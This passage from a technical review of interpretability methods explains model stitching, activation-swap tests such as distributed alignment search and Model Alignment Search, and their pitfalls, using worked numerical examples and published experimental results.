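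Gorbett and Jana conclude that the sender's capacity limits performance. Insulla and colleagues' result for linear receivers would predict this, so the high scores are little evidence that the models compute in similar ways. Across 34 pairs, the quality of generated text depended strongly on how similarly the two models split text into tokens. Affine maps worked only at the last one or two layers, which Gorbett and Jana themselves interpret as similarity in the output space, not shared reasoning.

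*NinaXander* (Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) joined models with different architectures at earlier layers. Pythia is a transformer, and RWKV is a recurrent network that carries a fixed-size state from token to token. The adapter translated activations through a shared space and included a normalization step, so it was more flexible than an affine map. With the first 5 layers of Pythia and the last 27 of RWKV, the combined model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions was not significantly different from RWKV's. But no combination matched Pythia, the stronger model, and predictions became much worse on Wikipedia text, which the adapter had not been trained on. The two models were also a favourable pair because they had the same tokenizer, depth and layer width, and largely the same pretraining text.

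## What a successful or failed stitch does not show

A low stitching penalty means that a simple map can turn the sender's activations into ones that the receiver's late layers can use to get the right answer. Researchers have often also taken it to mean that the two networks extract similar information from their inputs. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) tested this interpretation in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, on networks they had trained to use different information.

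### Colours stitched into a digit classifier

Smith and colleagues gave each class of MNIST digit its own background colour, so that a network could classify an image by either shape or colour. They trained one ResNet-18 (an 18-layer image classifier) to label images by digit, with the background varying at random, and another to label them by background, with the digit varying at random. Like the two pneumonia classifiers from the first section, these networks rely on different cues.

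They then stitched the colour network into the digit network, using images on which the cues agreed. The stitched network was more accurate than the digit network alone at every cut. At the earliest cut, it scored 99.9%, compared with 97.8% for the digit network. By the usual standard, the two networks are fully compatible.

This experiment follows the ordinary procedure, but the colour network may pass on information about shape even though it never learned to use it. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues removed the digits altogether. They trained a sender on plain coloured images and a receiver on grey digits, then trained and tested the stitch on plain coloured images, with each colour assigned to one of the receiver's ten outputs. The receiver's accuracy on digits was 99.0%. The stitched networks reached 100% accuracy on the coloured images at every cut.

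Closing the loophole changed the stitch's task to classifying colours, which the receiver had never learned to do. The next table gives results for larger networks. In its first two rows, the task is also new to the receiver. In the last two, the classes stay the same and only the style of the images changes. Each stitch was trained and tested on the sender's kind of data, and the last column gives the baseline it had to beat.

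| Sender and receiver | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Output layer | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered noise into ImageNet network | 4.8% | 4.1% | 96.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet network into birdsong network | 15.4% | 19.0% | 25.0% | 46.2% | 75.6% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| ImageNet network into Stylized network | 58.4% | 58.6% | 61.5% | 65.3% | 70.4% | 74.3% | 60.2% |
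| Stylized network into ImageNet network | 10.6% | 11.2% | 17.6% | 30.3% | 45.5% | 49.2% | 76.1% |

*The column headings show the part of the receiver just after the cut.*

The first row has no sending network. For each of 1,000 classes, Smith and colleagues drew a random vector and used many noisy copies of it in place of a sender's activations. The baseline is the receiver's accuracy on photographs, which are much harder to classify than tight clusters, so beating it is less impressive than it looks. The more important result is that several frozen blocks of an ImageNet network could classify these random clusters almost perfectly.

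The birdsong result is weaker evidence. The receiver had learned to recognise ten kinds of bird from spectrograms of their songs, and the stitch assigned ten classes of photograph to its ten outputs. The stitch beat the baseline only at the last cut, just before a linear output layer. Insulla and colleagues' result for linear receivers implies that a stitch there tests only the sender.

The Stylized network was trained on ImageNet photographs altered so that local texture no longer predicts the class, which pushes a network towards using shape. Ordinary ImageNet networks rely more on texture, yet one of them was successfully stitched into the Stylized network from the third block on.

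### Why separable clusters are enough

Smith and colleagues think these stitches worked mainly because the sender's activations formed well-separated clusters, one for each class. The stitch only has to move each cluster to a place the receiver assigns to the right output, whatever the cluster originally stood for.

A simple affine map can match one network's colour classes to another's digit classes. Suppose the sender has a unit that is near 0 for red images and near 1 for green ones, and the receiver has a unit that is near 5 for the digit 0 and near −5 for the digit 1. The map T(h) = 5 − 10h sends red to the digit 0 and green to the digit 1. More generally, an affine map can send ten cluster centres to any ten chosen points, as long as the original centres don't all lie in a space of fewer than nine dimensions. If the clusters are tight, the activations around each centre land close to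 the chosen point.

Two further experiments support this explanation. When Smith and colleagues made the noise clusters wider, accuracy at one cut of a digit network fell from 99.7%, which was above the receiver's own 98%, to 96.0%, which was below it. They also stitched a digit network to itself with the labels shifted by one, so that the right answer for a picture of a 7 was "8". This worked at the later cuts, with some loss of accuracy at the early ones. The network's activations for 7s and 8s must differ for it to tell the digits apart, but the stitch still mapped each class to the next.

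Weakening the map by penalising the size of its weights didn't help. With a mild penalty, a colour network still stitched into a digit network with at least 99.9% accuracy. Stronger penalties made many of these stitches fail, but they also made stitching the colour network to itself fail.

In the untrained-sender control with the coloured images, a sender with random weights also reached 100% at every cut, because colours remain in separate clusters after passing through random filters. Smith and colleagues see this as further support for their explanation. Anyone who had run this control would also have known that the colour task was too easy to reveal much about what a sender had learned.

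Smith and colleagues also dispute that a negative penalty identifies the better representation. On images where the cues agreed, the plain-colour sender raised the digit network's accuracy from 97.8% to 99.9%. In the other direction, the digit sender raised the plain-colour network's accuracy from 68.6% to 98.5%, so by this measure each network appears better than the other. Stitching the digit network to itself also raised its accuracy, to 99.5%, which shows that the stitch did more than translate.

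A self-stitch, which inserts the stitch into a single model, is a useful baseline because the stitch itself adds capacity. In *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) inserted the same trainable stitch into each of two large vision models separately and compared the results with those of the stitched pair. The pair did better at every cut they tested, so the stitch's extra capacity did not explain the whole gain.

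### What a perfect stitch does establish

Almudévar and Ortega consider an idealised case in which the map can be any function and the receiver's late layers make the best possible use of their own activations. They prove that a perfect stitch then exists if and only if the sender's layer contains all the information that the receiver's layer has about the correct answer. When colour and digit always agree, a layer that represents only colour meets this condition, so the colour network stitches successfully, as the theorem predicts.

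A stitch tests only one direction. The sender may contain much more information than the receiver, so a claim that two layers are equivalent needs successful stitches in both directions. Almudévar and Ortega suggest dividing the stitched accuracy by the receiver's own accuracy in each direction and reporting the lower ratio.

A stitching result also applies only to the task used in the test. If two layers hold the same information about whether a picture shows a cat, a dog or a lorry, they must also hold the same information about whether it shows an animal. The reverse does not follow, so stitching on a task with few classes reveals little about finer distinctions. More detailed labels make the test stricter.

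### Stitching layers at different depths

Bansal and colleagues stitched layers at matching depths. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) also stitched layers at different depths. They trained 16 small ResNets with 10 to 18 layers on CIFAR-10 and stitched every block of each network into every block of all 16 networks, including its own. They expected a sender's layer to match one or two receiver layers at a similar depth.

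A sender's layer stitched well into nearly every receiver layer at the same relative depth or earlier, with accuracy near 90%. Stitching from early layers into much later ones did not work. Untrained networks mostly scored low, so the high accuracy was not simply the result of an easy task.

A simple stitch from an early layer to a much later one in the same network cannot reproduce the nonlinear layers it skips, even though those layers show that a perfect map exists. A stitch from a late layer back to an early one only has to pass on the class, which the network has already computed by that point.

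Hernandez and colleagues also considered whether the stitch was producing activations that led to the right class but were unlike any the receiver normally has. They measured how far the stitched activations were from the receiver's own. The distances were typically larger than for a map trained to match activations, but not by enough to show whether this was happening.

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found stronger evidence for this possibility. They trained ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, varying only the initial weights within each architecture, and tested each comparison method in two ways. A method should rate a layer as most similar to itself within one network, and to the layer at the same position in another network with the same architecture. The table shows how often each method picked the expected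 layer.

| Method | Within a ResNet-18 | Within a transformer | Between ResNet-18s | Between transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stitch trained on labels | 63.75% | 24.17% | 35.28% | 10.00% |
| Stitch fitted by direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.39% | 11.85% |
| Direct matching, scored by distance between activations | 100% | 100% | 92.50% | 25.19% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.11% | 34.81% |
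| Procrustes | 100% | 100% | 19.17% | 18.33% |
| PWCCA | 100% | 100% | 12.50% | 8.33% |

Guessing would give 12.5% for the ResNets, which have eight blocks, and 8.3% for the transformers, which have twelve. The check between networks assumes that a layer does the same thing whatever the seed, which an earlier section gave reasons to doubt. The check within a network is much harder to dispute. Some failures may be near ties, since distant layers often scored as high as the layer itself, but a measure that can't separate distant layers is of little use for locating a shared mechanism.

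Balogh and Jelasity then trained a detector for each layer to distinguish the layer's usual activations from those it produces on unrelated images. In most cases, the detector completely separated the receiver's usual activations from those produced by a stitch trained on labels. This happened even for some layers stitched to themselves, where the map initially changed nothing. Training on labels had moved the activations outside their normal range because this improved accuracy.

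Direct matching, by contrast, gave a low score whenever the stitched activations looked abnormal to the detector. Balogh and Jelasity therefore recommend it for measuring similarity, although, as the previous section explained, it can be too strict about activations that later layers ignore. Their evidence comes only from image classifiers, and they say it is unclear how general the problem is.

### Why a failed stitch is ambiguous

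A high penalty may mean that the sender lacks information the receiver needs, or that training failed to find a good map. Mai and colleagues stitched the second layer of DINOv2, a vision model trained on images alone, into SigLIP2, a vision model trained on images and text. Both models have 24 layers. The stitch was a small network with one hidden layer, and the task was to classify satellite images.

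The stitched model scored 25.1% when the stitch was trained on labels, starting from random weights. Mai and colleagues then trained the stitch in two stages, first to reproduce SigLIP2's final features and then on the labels. Accuracy rose to 51.7% with the same models, cut and type of stitch. Simple classifiers on the final features of the two intact models scored 46.7% and 53.5%. Someone who had tried only the first method would have concluded that the layers were incompatible.

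Mai and colleagues think the first method failed because the training signal had to pass back through many frozen layers to reach the stitch. Starting from a stitch that matched SigLIP2's activations at the cut gave only 33.1%. Small errors at the cut could grow in later layers.

A stitch's initial weights can matter as much as the training method. When Smith and colleagues stitched noise into an early layer of one image network, accuracy ranged from about 40% to 80% depending on those weights. Csiszárik and colleagues' stitches were also sensitive to their initial weights.

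Whether a stitch succeeds also depends on the form of the map. In the section on similarity indices, network A held x1 and x2, while network D held x1 and the product x1·x2. If D's late layers need the product, no affine stitch from A can supply it, even though it can be computed from x1 and x2.

Finally, a stitch may fail just because the sender is worse at the task. Smith and colleagues suggest this for the failed stitch from the Stylized network into the ImageNet network, since the Stylized network was only 56% accurate on its own kind of images. Comparing the two networks' accuracies would have revealed that difference without stitching.

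Balogh and Jelasity argue that a failed label-trained stitch can still be evidence that two layers are not similar, because the test is lenient. That inference is reasonable only if training would probably have found a working stitch if one existed. At a minimum, a researcher should try several starting points and training losses, and check that the receiver can be stitched to itself at the same cut.

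### Training the stitch on inputs the sender cannot tell apart

The main proposed repair deals with successful stitches between networks that use different cues. It relies on identically represented inputs, which Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, introduced. For a network whose chosen layer computes f, an input x′ is identically represented with x if

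‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖ ≤ δ

for some small δ. To find one, the researcher starts from random pixels and adjusts them by gradient descent until the layer's activations nearly match those for x. The resulting image contains what the layer responds to in x, but may differ from x in everything the layer ignores.

A second network that ignores the same things should also respond to x and x′ in the same way. Nanda and colleagues tested this by computing CKA between the second network's activations on the original images and its activations on the generated ones. For two ResNet-18s trained from different seeds, the score was 0.61 in one direction and 0.56 in the other, although ordinary CKA between the networks was 0.97. For two networks trained to resist adversarial images (images altered to cause errors), the score was about 0.94 in both directions. The scores depend heavily on the choice of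 generated images, though. Every pair scored below 0.1 when Nanda and colleagues chose images to change the second network's response as much as possible.

Athanasiadis and colleagues build this idea into stitching, in a method they call invariance-aware stitching.

1. For each training image x, generate an image x′ that the sender represents almost identically at the cut.
2. Run x′ through the sender and through the whole receiver.
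3. Fit the stitch so that the stitched network matches the receiver's response to x′.
4. Test on ordinary images, and measure how closely the stitched network's output probabilities agree with the receiver's.

To see why this works, suppose colour c and shape s are each 1 or −1 and are always equal in ordinary images. The sender's layer holds c and the receiver's holds s. Ordinary stitching finds the map T(h) = h, which appears to work perfectly. The generated images keep the colour, but nothing fixes their shape, so suppose s is random in them. The best prediction of s from c is then 0 for every image, so a stitch trained on the generated images carries no information when tested on ordinary ones.

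The stitch's training targets have to come from the receiver. If the stitch is trained on the original image's label instead, the label still follows the colour, and training again produces T(h) = h. Athanasiadis and colleagues confirmed that training on labels gave little protection against this.

In the main experiment, the receiver was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The senders were the receiver itself, a copy trained from another seed, a network that had learned its features without labels, and a network trained on images with a coloured pixel pattern for each class. The last network relied so heavily on the patterns that it did little better than guessing on ordinary images. On images with the patterns, ordinary stitching still gave high agreement for this network at deep cuts, whether the stitch was fitted to labels, outputs or activations. Direct matching therefore doesn't solve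 the problem of different cues. With invariance-aware stitching, agreement for the pattern network quickly fell to chance, and the four senders ranked in the expected order.

The method also made it harder for the stitch to learn cues that neither network had learned. Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched a network trained on ten ImageNet classes into the CIFAR-10 network, using images with pixel patterns that neither network had seen in training. Ordinary stitches learned to use the patterns, while invariance-aware stitches used them much less, often hardly at all.

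Networks trained to resist adversarial images had looked similar to ordinary networks under standard stitching. The new method showed clear differences between them. Agreement was highest between pairs of resistant networks, which fits Nanda and colleagues' finding that such networks ignore many of the same things.

Nobody has an independent measure of how similar these networks are, so Athanasiadis and colleagues judged the results by whether they matched intuition. In one of the simplest checks, they stitched a larger vision transformer to itself, so the right map only had to leave the activations unchanged. Fitting the stitch to the receiver's outputs did not recover that map. No single way of fitting the stitch was best for every architecture, and matching outputs still allowed some use of unseen cues.

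A low score is also hard to interpret. The generated images start as noise and need not resemble photographs. Two networks may use the same cue in every real image but respond differently to the generated ones, as Nanda and colleagues' scores for different seeds suggest. The test is therefore strict, and a drop in score should be compared with the drop for two networks trained with the same recipe. Athanasiadis and colleagues tested only image classifiers. Text would need a different way of generating inputs, because gradient descent cannot adjust words by small amounts as it can pixels.

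## Testing shared causal structure by swapping activations

A stitch replaces everything the receiver has computed up to the cut, so its success doesn't show which variables the two networks share. A more specific test is to replace only the activations thought to hold one variable and check whether the output changes as it should given that variable's new value.

The test relies on causal abstraction, which the first section introduced as a relation between a network and an algorithm. An alignment map links the algorithm's variables to parts of the network's activations. For the relation to hold, changing a part must have the same effect on the output as changing the matching variable.

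### One swap, step by step

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. Suppose we think the network adds a and b first and holds the result in a group of units, L. An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, tests this in four steps.

1. Run the network on a base input, such as (1, 2, 3). It outputs 6.
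2. Run it on a source input, such as (4, 5, 1), and record the activations of L.
3. Run it on the base input again, but overwrite the activations of L with the recorded ones.
4. Make the same change in the algorithm, and compare the two outputs.

If L holds a + b, the source's 9 replaces the base's 3, and the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. If L holds b + c, the source's 6 replaces the base's 5, and the output should be 1 + 6 = 7. Without the swap, the network outputs 6 on the base and 10 on the source.

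A probe is weaker evidence than a swap because it may recover a + b from activations that the network never uses. A swap changes the output only if later layers use what L holds.

One pair of inputs is rarely enough to tell what L holds. The swap above also gives 7 if L holds a + c. In Geiger and colleagues' illustration, the source (4, 5, 6) gives 12 whether L holds a + b or b + c. Researchers therefore run many swaps and report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's. Here is a made-up batch of five swaps.

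| Base | Source | Prediction if L holds a + b | Prediction if L holds b + c | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 5, 1) | 12 | 7 | 12 |
| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 5, 6) | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| (2, 0, 5) | (3, 1, 4) | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| (6, 1, 1) | (2, 2, 7) | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| (0, 4, 2) | (5, 3, 3) | 10 | 6 | 9 |

The IIA is 4/5 = 80% for a + b and 1/5 = 20% for b + c. The 20% comes entirely from the second pair, which can't distinguish the two hypotheses. A batch of mostly such pairs would give both hypotheses a high score. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that causal abstraction theory doesn't specify which interventions to test, so the researcher has to choose pairs for which the rival algorithms predict different outputs.

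Even an IIA of 100% would not show that L holds the sum of a and b. L might hold the two numbers separately, and the network might add them later. Copying both numbers has the same effect on the output as copying their sum.

### Distributed alignment search

The variable also may not belong to any particular group of units. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a tiny network that computes "p and q" for two bits. Its hidden layer is the input (p, q) rotated by 20 degrees, and the network outputs "true" if the two hidden activations add up to more than 1.8.

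With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, copying the first hidden unit across should change the answer to "true" if that unit holds p. The hidden activations are (−0.34, 0.94) for the base and (0.60, 1.28) for the source, so the swap gives (0.60, 0.94). These add up to 1.54, and the answer stays "false". But if we first rotate the layer back by 20 degrees, its coordinates are exactly p and q. Swapping the first coordinate and then undoing the rotation changes the answer to "true". So the network holds p along a direction that mixes both units.

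Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation from data.

1. Choose an algorithm, one of its variables, a layer, and the number of dimensions k that the variable may occupy.
2. Collect pairs of base and source inputs, and use the algorithm to compute the right output after each swap.
3. For each pair, rotate both activation vectors, copy the first k coordinates from the source to the base, rotate back, and run the remaining layers.
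4. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent until the outputs match the algorithm's. The network's own weights stay frozen.
5. Measure IIA on new pairs.

With activations written as columns, step 3 is

h_new = R⁻¹[(I − D)·R·h_base + D·R·h_source]

where R is the rotation and D is a diagonal matrix with ones in the first k places and zeros elsewhere. Standard DAS requires trying several values of k by hand, as *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) notes. A variant called Boundless DAS learns the size as well.

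Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, meaning that the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. They hypothesised that the network first computes whether the objects in each pair are equal, then compares the two results. In the first layer of a 16-unit network, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00, where guessing gives 0.50. A search over groups of whole units reached only 0.60. In the third layer, DAS fell to 0.50. These scores are the best of three runs and were measured on the training swaps, so they are stronger evidence that a suitable rotation exists than that it generalises.

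They also checked for the ambiguity between a sum and its parts, and in this network they could not split the part that held "the first pair is equal" into parts that held the objects themselves. The second test was on BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word. DAS found a perfect match (100% IIA) for a variable recording whether the first word implies the second, as "dog" implies "mammal". But a second rotation split that variable almost perfectly into the identities of the two words, so BERT had stored the words there rather than the relation between them.

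### Testing two networks against one algorithm

One way to compare two networks is to test each against the same algorithm. Geiger, Lu and colleagues did this in 2021 with BERT and an LSTM, an older recurrent design, on the task of judging whether one sentence implies another when both contain words like "every", "no" and "not". The algorithm computes how matching phrases are related and combines the results. BERT partly matched this structure, while the LSTM showed no sign of it. BERT was also 88% accurate and the LSTM only 46%, so the activation swaps helped explain a known difference in behaviour rather than reveal a hidden one.

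When the search fails for both networks, the comparison is inconclusive. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) searched two versions of a language model, from different stages of post-training, for a variable that holds the carry in column addition. Boundless DAS was trained on 1,024 pairs of problems, and on 64 held-out pairs its swaps produced the exact predicted answer in 1.6% of cases for one version and 12.5% for the other. Accuracy was also low on the pairs used to choose among training runs, so the search had not found a usable carry in either version. The models may not store one, or they may store it at another layer or in a form that a rotation can't isolate.

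When both networks match the same algorithm, they share it only at the level of its variables. A single network can also match several algorithms, as the first section showed.

### Swapping activations between networks

The other way is to copy a variable directly from one network into the other. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, combines DAS with stitching for this purpose. Model Alignment Search (MAS) learns one rotation for each network, along with a scaling factor. The rotations are meant to put the shared variable in the same k coordinates in both networks. For two layers of equal width, a swap from network 2 into network 1 is

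h_new = Q₁⁻¹[(I − D)·Q₁·h₁ + D·Q₂·h₂]

where Q₁ and Q₂ are the scaled rotations. If both networks add three numbers and hold a + b, we could run network 1 on (1, 2, 3), copy in the variable from network 2 on (4, 5, 1), and expect 12.

Training includes swaps in both directions between the networks and swaps within each network. The within-network swaps encourage each rotation to separate the activity that affects behaviour from the rest. Grant reports the IIA of the worst direction, so two networks don't count as a match if swaps work in only one direction. The researcher can also treat everything that affects behaviour as a single variable, in which case the expected output after a swap is whatever the source network would have produced.

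Grant's main task was counting. A network received between 1 and 20 items followed by a signal, then had to produce the same number of response tokens and stop. Some networks were GRUs, a type of recurrent network, and others were two-layer transformers. All were more than 99.99% accurate.

Between GRUs trained from different seeds, MAS worked well at both the input embeddings and the hidden states. RSA gave the embeddings a low score, but this was partly due to its use of rank correlation and mostly disappeared with ordinary correlation. Between GRUs and transformers, RSA and CKA suggested substantial similarity in the hidden states, but the IIA was low. According to earlier work by Grant and others, this is because the transformers recompute the count from the earlier tokens at every step, so overwriting their hidden state at one step doesn't give them a new count. The hidden states therefore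 have different causal roles in the two kinds of network, even though both produce the same answers.

A further experiment shows that the two ways of comparing networks can give different results. Grant trained other GRUs to produce the count modulo 4, or the count rounded to the nearest multiple of 3. DAS matched each of these networks, and the original counting network, to an algorithm with a single number variable. But MAS swaps of that variable between networks trained on different tasks were less successful than DAS swaps within one network. The networks all have a number variable, but they encode it differently. The first section's two codes for a count, a line and the corners of a square, would also fail this test, because no rotation turns one into the other.

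Grant also fine-tuned copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek language model on toxic or nontoxic text. IIA was higher between two toxic models than between a toxic and a nontoxic one, but the nontoxic models showed no such significant difference. Grant presents this as a proof of principle. The result doesn't yet show that MAS can detect toxicity that isn't apparent from the models' outputs.

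MAS differs from stitching in several ways.

| | Stitching | Model Alignment Search |
|---|---|---|
| What a swap replaces | The receiver's whole activation vector | Only the coordinates assigned to the shared variable |
| Direction | One direction per map | All directions, including swaps within each network |
| Maps needed for 10 networks | 90, for every direction | 10 |
| Activity that the sender's own later layers ignore | The map can use it | The map should leave it out, if the separation succeeds |

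The number of dimensions a map needed depended on what the swap replaced. Between counting GRUs, stitching worked almost perfectly with a rank-2 map, which passes on only two dimensions, while DAS and MAS needed at least four. A stitch replaces the whole vector, so it only has to produce one workable vector for each behaviour and doesn't have to reproduce the receiver's normal variation. MAS becomes equivalent to stitching if it swaps all the coordinates.

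Grant acknowledges that MAS doesn't guarantee that irrelevant activity is removed. MAS also doesn't solve the problem of cues that always agree, such as colour and digit in the earlier stitching experiment, so the inputs still need to include cases where the cues conflict.

### If any map is allowed, any algorithm fits

The most serious objection to these methods concerns the alignment map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under five assumptions, if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it. The proof covers swaps that use values from real inputs.

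- The possible inputs can be listed, as with text or digital images.
- No layer gives two different inputs exactly the same activations.
- At every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

For example, suppose an adding network computes b + c first. Every input has its own activation vector, so a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from its vector and output a + b. After a swap, the map has to turn the altered variables back into activations. The combination of values is usually new, so the map can assign it any vector that makes the later layers output 12. The map thus produces a perfect IIA for a + b, even if the network never computes that sum.

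Constructing the map in the proof requires complete knowledge of the network, so Sutter and colleagues also tested whether training could find such a map. They replaced the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network. On the task of comparing two pairs of objects, this method reached over 80% IIA for an untrained network. In trained networks, IIA no longer fell at the third layer as it had with the rotation, so conclusions about where a variable is stored can depend on the choice of map.

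They then tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm had one variable, for the order in which the names appear. The two smallest models never learned the task, yet the algorithm could be aligned with them too. The IIA was 100% for untrained models of every size. The theorem does not cover these results, because it assumes that the network solves the task.

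The objection also applies to comparing networks. If flexible maps can match both networks to any algorithm, then matching both to the same algorithm is not evidence that they share it.

One reply is to restrict the map to rotations, as DAS and MAS normally do. The theorem doesn't cover this case, and the experiments give it some support. For the largest Pythia model, the IIA of a linear map rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while the most flexible map scored near 100% throughout. But restricting the map assumes that the network stores its variables linearly, and there is evidence that some networks don't. A linear map can also learn part of the task itself, since its IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy.

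Another reply is to test on held-out cases. Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps worked on new sentences but failed when the names in them had not appeared in training. An ordinary test set would have missed this failure, so the held-out cases have to differ from the training cases in a way that shouldn't matter to the algorithm.

A third check is to run the same test on an untrained network. Geiger, Wu and colleagues did this with DAS and found that it couldn't raise IIA above chance when the hidden layer was small. It could when the layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input, because there was more random structure to search. Researchers should therefore report a score alongside the score for an untrained network of the same size, using the same kind of map. Repeating both tests with simpler and more complex maps shows how much the result depends on the map. Researchers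 still haven't agreed on how complex a map may be, and those who use probes haven't settled this question either.

### The interpretability illusion

A linear map can also mislead because, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, a swap can create a variable that the network doesn't normally use.

Suppose a layer has two units. The first is 1 on input A and −1 on input B, but later layers ignore it. The second is 0 on both inputs, though later layers would respond to it if it became active. The network instead uses a value t, which is also 1 on A and −1 on B but reaches the output by another route. The output is the sign of t + 2 × (second unit).

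Swapping along a direction v of length 1 gives

h_new = h_B + (p_A − p_B)·v

where p_A and p_B measure how far each activation vector extends along v. For v = (1, 1)/√2, the difference p_A − p_B is √2, so the swap adds (1, 1) to B's vector (−1, 0). The result is (0, 1). The second unit is now active, and the output changes from −1 to the sign of −1 + 2, which is 1. It looks as if v carries the variable. But swapping either unit alone has no effect, and on normal inputs this layer contributes nothing to the answer.

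Makelov and colleagues found a case of this in GPT-2 small on the same kind of name-completion task. Using DAS, they found a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to encode the position of the names, though earlier analysis had found that the layer contributed almost nothing. They expect such directions in most MLP layers between two components that pass a feature along the residual stream. They also give a successful example, a direction in the residual stream whose role they confirmed with further experiments. They think swaps in the residual stream are less prone to the illusion.

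The example above could also be described as one where the directions (1, 1) and (−1, 1) both differ between A and B and both affect the output, but their effects cancel. On this view, v really does carry the variable, and the swap merely stops the effects from cancelling. Makelov and colleagues accept that the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent, but find it implausible that so many layers contain pairs of variables that cancel exactly.

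Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers explanations that most people would find intuitive and desirable. They attributed the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their maps. Geiger also co-authored the version of the illusion paper published that year, so the two sides agreed on some points. Under either definition, a change in the output does not by itself show that the network normally uses the direction. A practical check is to split v into the part that has no effect on the output of later weights and the part that does, and to swap each separately.

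### Activations the network never produces

In the example, the swap produced the vector (0, 1), although the second unit is 0 on every normal input. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that swaps often take a network outside its normal range. Suppose the activations for one class fill a disc of radius r. Taking the first coordinate from the point (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, at a distance of √2r from its centre. They prove that enough swaps of this kind will produce a point outside a region of any shape except a box with sides parallel to the axes. They also measured the shift for DAS and two other common methods, and in each case it was larger than the normal variation.

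This can be harmless, for example when a coordinate has an unusual size and later layers use only its sign. But it can also activate parts of the network that are normally off. Grant and colleagues construct a network with three hidden ReLU units that outputs "A" when the sum of their activations is positive. Adding the average difference between the two classes to a class-B input changes the output to "A", as intended. For one of the two class-B inputs, though, the change comes entirely from the third unit, which is 0 on every normal input. In a slightly larger version, the same altered activations produce "A" in some contexts and an unrelated third output in others.

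They partly remedy this by training the rotation to produce realistic activations as well as correct outputs. If a swap should leave the adding network with a + b = 9 and c = 3, the researcher averages the network's activations on real inputs with those values. An extra loss term, the counterfactual latent loss, pulls the swapped activations towards that average. In a Boundless DAS experiment on a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small amount of this loss reduced the shift without lowering IIA.

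On artificial data, a version of the loss cut the shift from 0.032 to 0.007, and the rotation also worked better on classes outside its training set. But a silent part can still become active when the shift is small, and the loss doesn't distinguish harmless shifts from harmful ones. Grant also uses the loss in MAS when researchers can record from one of the two networks but not alter it, as is usual with a brain.

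### How many swaps are enough

An IIA from five swaps says little, even if the swaps themselves are sound. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats the score as an estimate of an average over all the inputs and swaps that the claim covers. If the researcher fixes the number of swaps n in advance and draws them at random, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate is off by no more than

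√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

For 95% confidence and a margin of 5 percentage points, this requires 738 swaps. With the 64 pairs in the carry experiment, the margin is 17 points, which is more than the gap between the two versions of the model. The formula is conservative, so a less conservative test might still distinguish them.

It also doesn't allow a researcher to keep checking the score and stop when it looks good. Asiaee handles this with confidence sequences, intervals that stay valid however often one checks. In Asiaee's experiments, a version that adapts to how much the scores vary needed 10 to 30 times fewer swaps than the basic version. Choosing the best of several candidates requires another correction, and the simplest is to divide δ by the number of candidates. For the best of 12 layers, this raises the number of swaps from 738 to 1,235 per layer.

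The choice of swaps can matter more than the number tested. Asiaee reduced a 512-unit layer of a digit classifier to the 256 units whose activations varied most, then compared the smaller network with the original under matching swaps. The two agreed 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. A report of IIA should therefore state how the researcher drew the swaps, and preferably give results for mild and severe ones. Asiaee's intervals account only for sampling error, so a flexible map on an untrained network could have a high score and a very narrow interval.

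## Finding and matching circuits in two models

Circuit analysis starts from the network, whereas the methods in the previous section start from an algorithm and search a network for the algorithm's variables. A researcher looks for the components, usually attention heads and MLP blocks, that the network needs for one task, then works out what each of them does. To compare two models, the researcher finds a circuit in each and checks whether the parts have the same roles.

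The best-known test case is indirect-object identification, the name-completion task from the previous section. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". Small language models can do this. Changing the last part to "Mary gave a drink to" makes "John" the right answer.

### The procedure

1. Define the task. This requires a set of inputs, a contrast input for each one that changes the answer and as little else as possible, and a measure of performance. Here the measure is usually the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one.
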